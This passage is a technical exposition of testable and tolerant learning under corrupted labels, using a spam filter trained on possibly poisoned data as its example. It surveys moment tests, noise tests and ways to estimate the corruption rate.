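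The provider cannot compare the two samples in every respect. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, note that testing whether d yes-or-no features are uniform takes on the order of 2^(d/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. For continuous features, no finite sample is enough. They propose comparing only the groups that a fixed class of rules can pick out. For each rule, they take the difference between the shares of messages it flags in the two distributions, and the *fooling distance* is the largest such difference in the class. If the class has VC dimension 20, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes on the order of 20/0.05² = 8,000 messages, although finding the rule with the largest difference may take a long time.

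A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a change in genuine mail since the provider collected the trusted sample.

### Accept with a guarantee, or reject

Many efficient algorithms for false labels assume that the features are Gaussian, which no finite sample can confirm. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pointed out that a learner can manage with less. In *testable learning*, an algorithm either accepts the data and returns a filter, or rejects the data. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

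- **Soundness:** For any distribution of examples, if the algorithm accepts, its filter disagrees with the labels at most ε more often than the best rule in the class.
- **Completeness:** If the features really have the assumed distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Acceptance therefore does not show that the features are Gaussian, only that any departure from the assumption has not spoiled the result.

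Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm for halfspaces has three steps:

1. Discard messages with extreme feature values.
2. Compute the average of every product of up to a fixed number of features, and reject if any average is too far from its Gaussian value. For a single feature, the averages of x, x² and x⁴ should be close to 0, 1 and 3.
3. Otherwise, run L1 polynomial regression.

These averages are called moments. Later work explains why matching them is enough, using a pair of sandwiching polynomials, one above the clean rule everywhere and one below it. The average gap between the two polynomials is a weighted sum of moments. If the moments match, the gap is about as small on the training data as on Gaussian data, so a good polynomial exists for L1 regression to find.

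The soundness condition concerns the labels the learner received, which may be false. In the newsletter attack, a testable learner could accept the data and return the filter that blocks all newsletters, because that filter disagrees with fewer labels than the correct one does. To conclude anything about the clean labels, the provider must also assume a limit on η. The accepted filter's true error is then at most 2η + ε, by the same argument as for ERM. If the training examples are independent draws from a corrupted distribution, this bound holds even when the adversary has changed features, because the learner tested the features as they arrived.

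### What testing costs

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm takes time of order d^(1/ε⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, compared with d^(1/ε²) for L1 regression without a test. At ε = 0.1, the exponents are 10,000 and 100. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan describe a follow-up that reduced their exponent to 1/ε², so for a single halfspace the test no longer changes the order of the exponent.

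For some other classes, a test takes far longer. The table shows how the time grows with ε fixed at 0.1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Class and assumed features | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces, Gaussian | d^(log k) | d^(k³) |
| Any function of k halfspaces, Gaussian | d^(k²) | d^(k⁵) |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | d^(√d) | At least 2^d |
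| Monotone rules, uniform on the hypercube | 2^(√d) | At least 2^d |

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved the lower bounds in the last two rows. An example with 1,000 yes-or-no features shows the difficulty with monotone rules. Suppose that all mail comes from 10⁶⁰ equally common messages, chosen at random, and that a coin toss has fixed the label of each. As in the earlier example of heavy contamination, some monotone rule then almost certainly fits all the labels. A sample of 10²⁹ examples will almost certainly not contain the same message twice, so to the learner the data look like uniform features with random labels, which it must accept. But it can only guess the label of a message it has not seen, so its filter is wrong half the time, while the best monotone rule is never wrong.

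### Accepting data that are slightly wrong

An adversary that cannot make a testable learner return a bad filter may still be able to make it reject. If the adversary replaces 100 of 10,000 messages with messages at x = 5, the average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 9.2, and the data fail a strict moment test. Departures from the assumed distribution that no adversary caused can have the same effect.

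A *tolerant* test must also accept any feature distribution within total variation distance τ of the assumed one. In return, the learned filter's error rate may exceed that of the best rule by up to τ + ε. Klivans and colleagues built such a test in 2025 using iterative polynomial filtering, which compares the data with a trusted unlabelled sample and removes suspicious messages. Their learner rejects if this step removes more than a fraction τ + ε/2 of the data, and otherwise runs L1 regression on what remains.

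Suppose τ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and there are 10,000 messages, so the learner rejects if the filter removes more than 1,000. With these settings, at most about a quarter of the messages the filter removes are genuine. If 500 messages do not belong to the assumed distribution, the filter removes at most about 667, plus an allowance for sampling error, so the learner accepts. Even if the final filter gets every removed message wrong, those messages add at most 10 percentage points to its disagreement rate.

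A learner that tests its assumption needs on the order of d^(2ℓ)/ε⁵ examples, where d is the number of features and ℓ is the degree of the sandwiching polynomials. Fitting a polynomial of that degree without a test takes about d^ℓ/ε² examples. With 100 features, ℓ = 4, ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, the learner needs 10²¹ examples with the test and 10¹⁰ without it.

The 2025 result was the first to cover functions of k halfspaces for any fixed log-concave distribution. Before it, the problem was open at this level of accuracy even for a single halfspace. However, the bound on ℓ is exponential, and its exponent contains 1/ε⁸, which is 100 million at ε = 0.1. The result therefore shows only that a polynomial running time is possible for fixed k and ε.

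The required polynomial degree is lower for Gaussian features. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, reduced it further, from exponential in k to about k⁵ for functions of k halfspaces, and from k⁶ to k³ for intersections. They place the rule between two functions that change gradually near its boundary, then approximate those functions with polynomials. For an intersection of eight halfspaces, k³ is 512, a degree still far too high for the algorithm to be practical.

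Two later papers remove ε from the exponent of d. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) covers functions of halfspaces if the learner may make (1 + c) times as many mistakes as the best rule, for a small constant c, and notes that its method fits testable learning. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives a bound for testable learning of intersections of k halfspaces. Its exponent is of order k³/c⁴, again for a constant c, and k³/c⁴ is still 80,000 for two halfspaces and c = 0.1.

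### Testing an assumption about the labels

A learner can also test whether the false labels are of the kind it assumes. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) does this for Massart noise, where the probability of a flipped label varies between messages but stays below one half by a fixed margin. The learner must accept the data if the noise is of this kind, the features are Gaussian, and the clean rule is a halfspace through the origin.

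An ordinary algorithm for Massart noise first proposes a halfspace. Another halfspace can fit the labels better only if more than half the labels contradict the proposal on the messages where the two disagree. The test has to rule this out for every other halfspace, and checking them one at a time would take exponential time. Goel and colleagues instead divide the messages into thin strips by the score the proposed halfspace gives them, and check a few moments in each strip. This takes polynomial time in d and 1/ε, whereas known testable learners for arbitrary false labels take about d^(1/ε²).

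If each label flips with probability exactly one half, learning is trivial because every classifier fits the labels equally well. Testable learning is still hard, because the learner must also establish that no halfspace fits better than chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish some data sets in which a halfspace does fit better from data with random labels. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) extends the positive result to halfspaces that do not pass through the origin.

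### Estimating the corruption rate

Under random label flips, the clean rule has the lowest disagreement rate, which is η. If the class contains that rule, the lowest rate in the class is therefore an estimate of η. Diochnos presents a method by Angluin and Laird that turns this into an upper limit. The learner tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on. In round r, it draws

2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ)

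new examples, where |H| is the number of rules, and stops if some rule's disagreement rate is more than 2^(−(r+2)) below the guess.

Suppose η is 0.2, there are a million rules and the provider wants 95% confidence. The first round uses about 580 examples and stops only if some rule disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of the labels. The best rule usually disagrees with about 20%, so the learner draws another 2,420 examples and tries an upper limit of 0.375. The threshold is now 31.25%, so the learner stops and keeps that limit. Using it instead of the true rate in the formula for ERM multiplies the number of examples required by 5.8. Diochnos's analysis implies that this factor never exceeds 16. However, the method must run ERM in every round, which is infeasible for many classes.

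If no rule in the class is perfect, the method counts the best rule's mistakes as noise, so its limit may be too high but is still safe. Flip rates that vary between messages are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, labels flip with probability 30% on newsletters and 1% on all other messages, so the clean rule disagrees with only about 2.5% of the labels. The method returns a limit of 1/4, which is below the flip rate for newsletters.

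An adversary that chooses which examples to corrupt can hide its corruption completely. Suppose c₁ is the clean rule, c₂ differs from it only on message v, and v makes up 30% of the mail. If the adversary flips every label on v, c₂ fits all the data, and the method returns 1/4 although η is 0.3. A trusted unlabelled sample lets the learner estimate how much corruption each rule would require if it were the clean one, as in Klivans and colleagues' 2026 algorithm. If every rule requires at least 6%, then η is at least about 6%. But the clean rule may require much more corruption than the lowest estimate, so this gives no upper limit on η.

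An audit can estimate the share of false labels even when an adversary chose them. If the provider's staff recheck 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find 50 false ones, the true share is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The adversary must not know in advance which labels the staff will check. The audit cannot count genuine messages that an adversary has deleted, or planted messages with correct labels.

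### When η is higher than assumed

Underestimating the corruption rate η can change the learned filter only if the algorithm takes η as an input. ERM and the 2025 filtering algorithm by Klivans and colleagues do not. If the provider assumes 1% corruption and the true rate is 5%, either algorithm returns the same filter as it would with the correct estimate, but the filter's error is only guaranteed to be at most about 10%, instead of 2%.

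Under random flips, ERM may also have too little data. A provider that plans for η = 0.1 when the true rate is 0.4 collects one sixteenth of the examples the formula requires, but it can correct this by collecting more.

More data does not help if an algorithm discards too few examples. In the earlier regression example with 10 false labels in 100, suppose hard thresholding sets aside only five points. Five false labels remain, and the fit settles at about 2.05 instead of 1. If the false labels gave the ratio 2,001 instead of 21, the fit would settle at about 106, and the adversary could make the error arbitrarily large by choosing more extreme labels.

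### After a rejection

A rejection is good evidence that some part of the assumption is false, since the learner would probably have accepted if the whole assumption held. It does not show which part is false or which examples are responsible, so the provider cannot use it to filter the data. Goel and colleagues suggest that the provider try the fast test for Massart noise first and, if it rejects, run a slower testable learner that allows arbitrary false labels.

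If that learner also rejects, the features are the likely problem. The provider can then try a tolerant test with a larger τ, or look for a usable part of the data instead of testing the whole, which is how Klivans and colleagues describe their algorithm for heavy contamination. That algorithm's error bound is useful only if some rule fits nearly all the data.

The provider could also generate messages from a distribution it knows and have people label them. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention this as a way to be sure of the features, but say that learners often cannot request labels for examples they choose.
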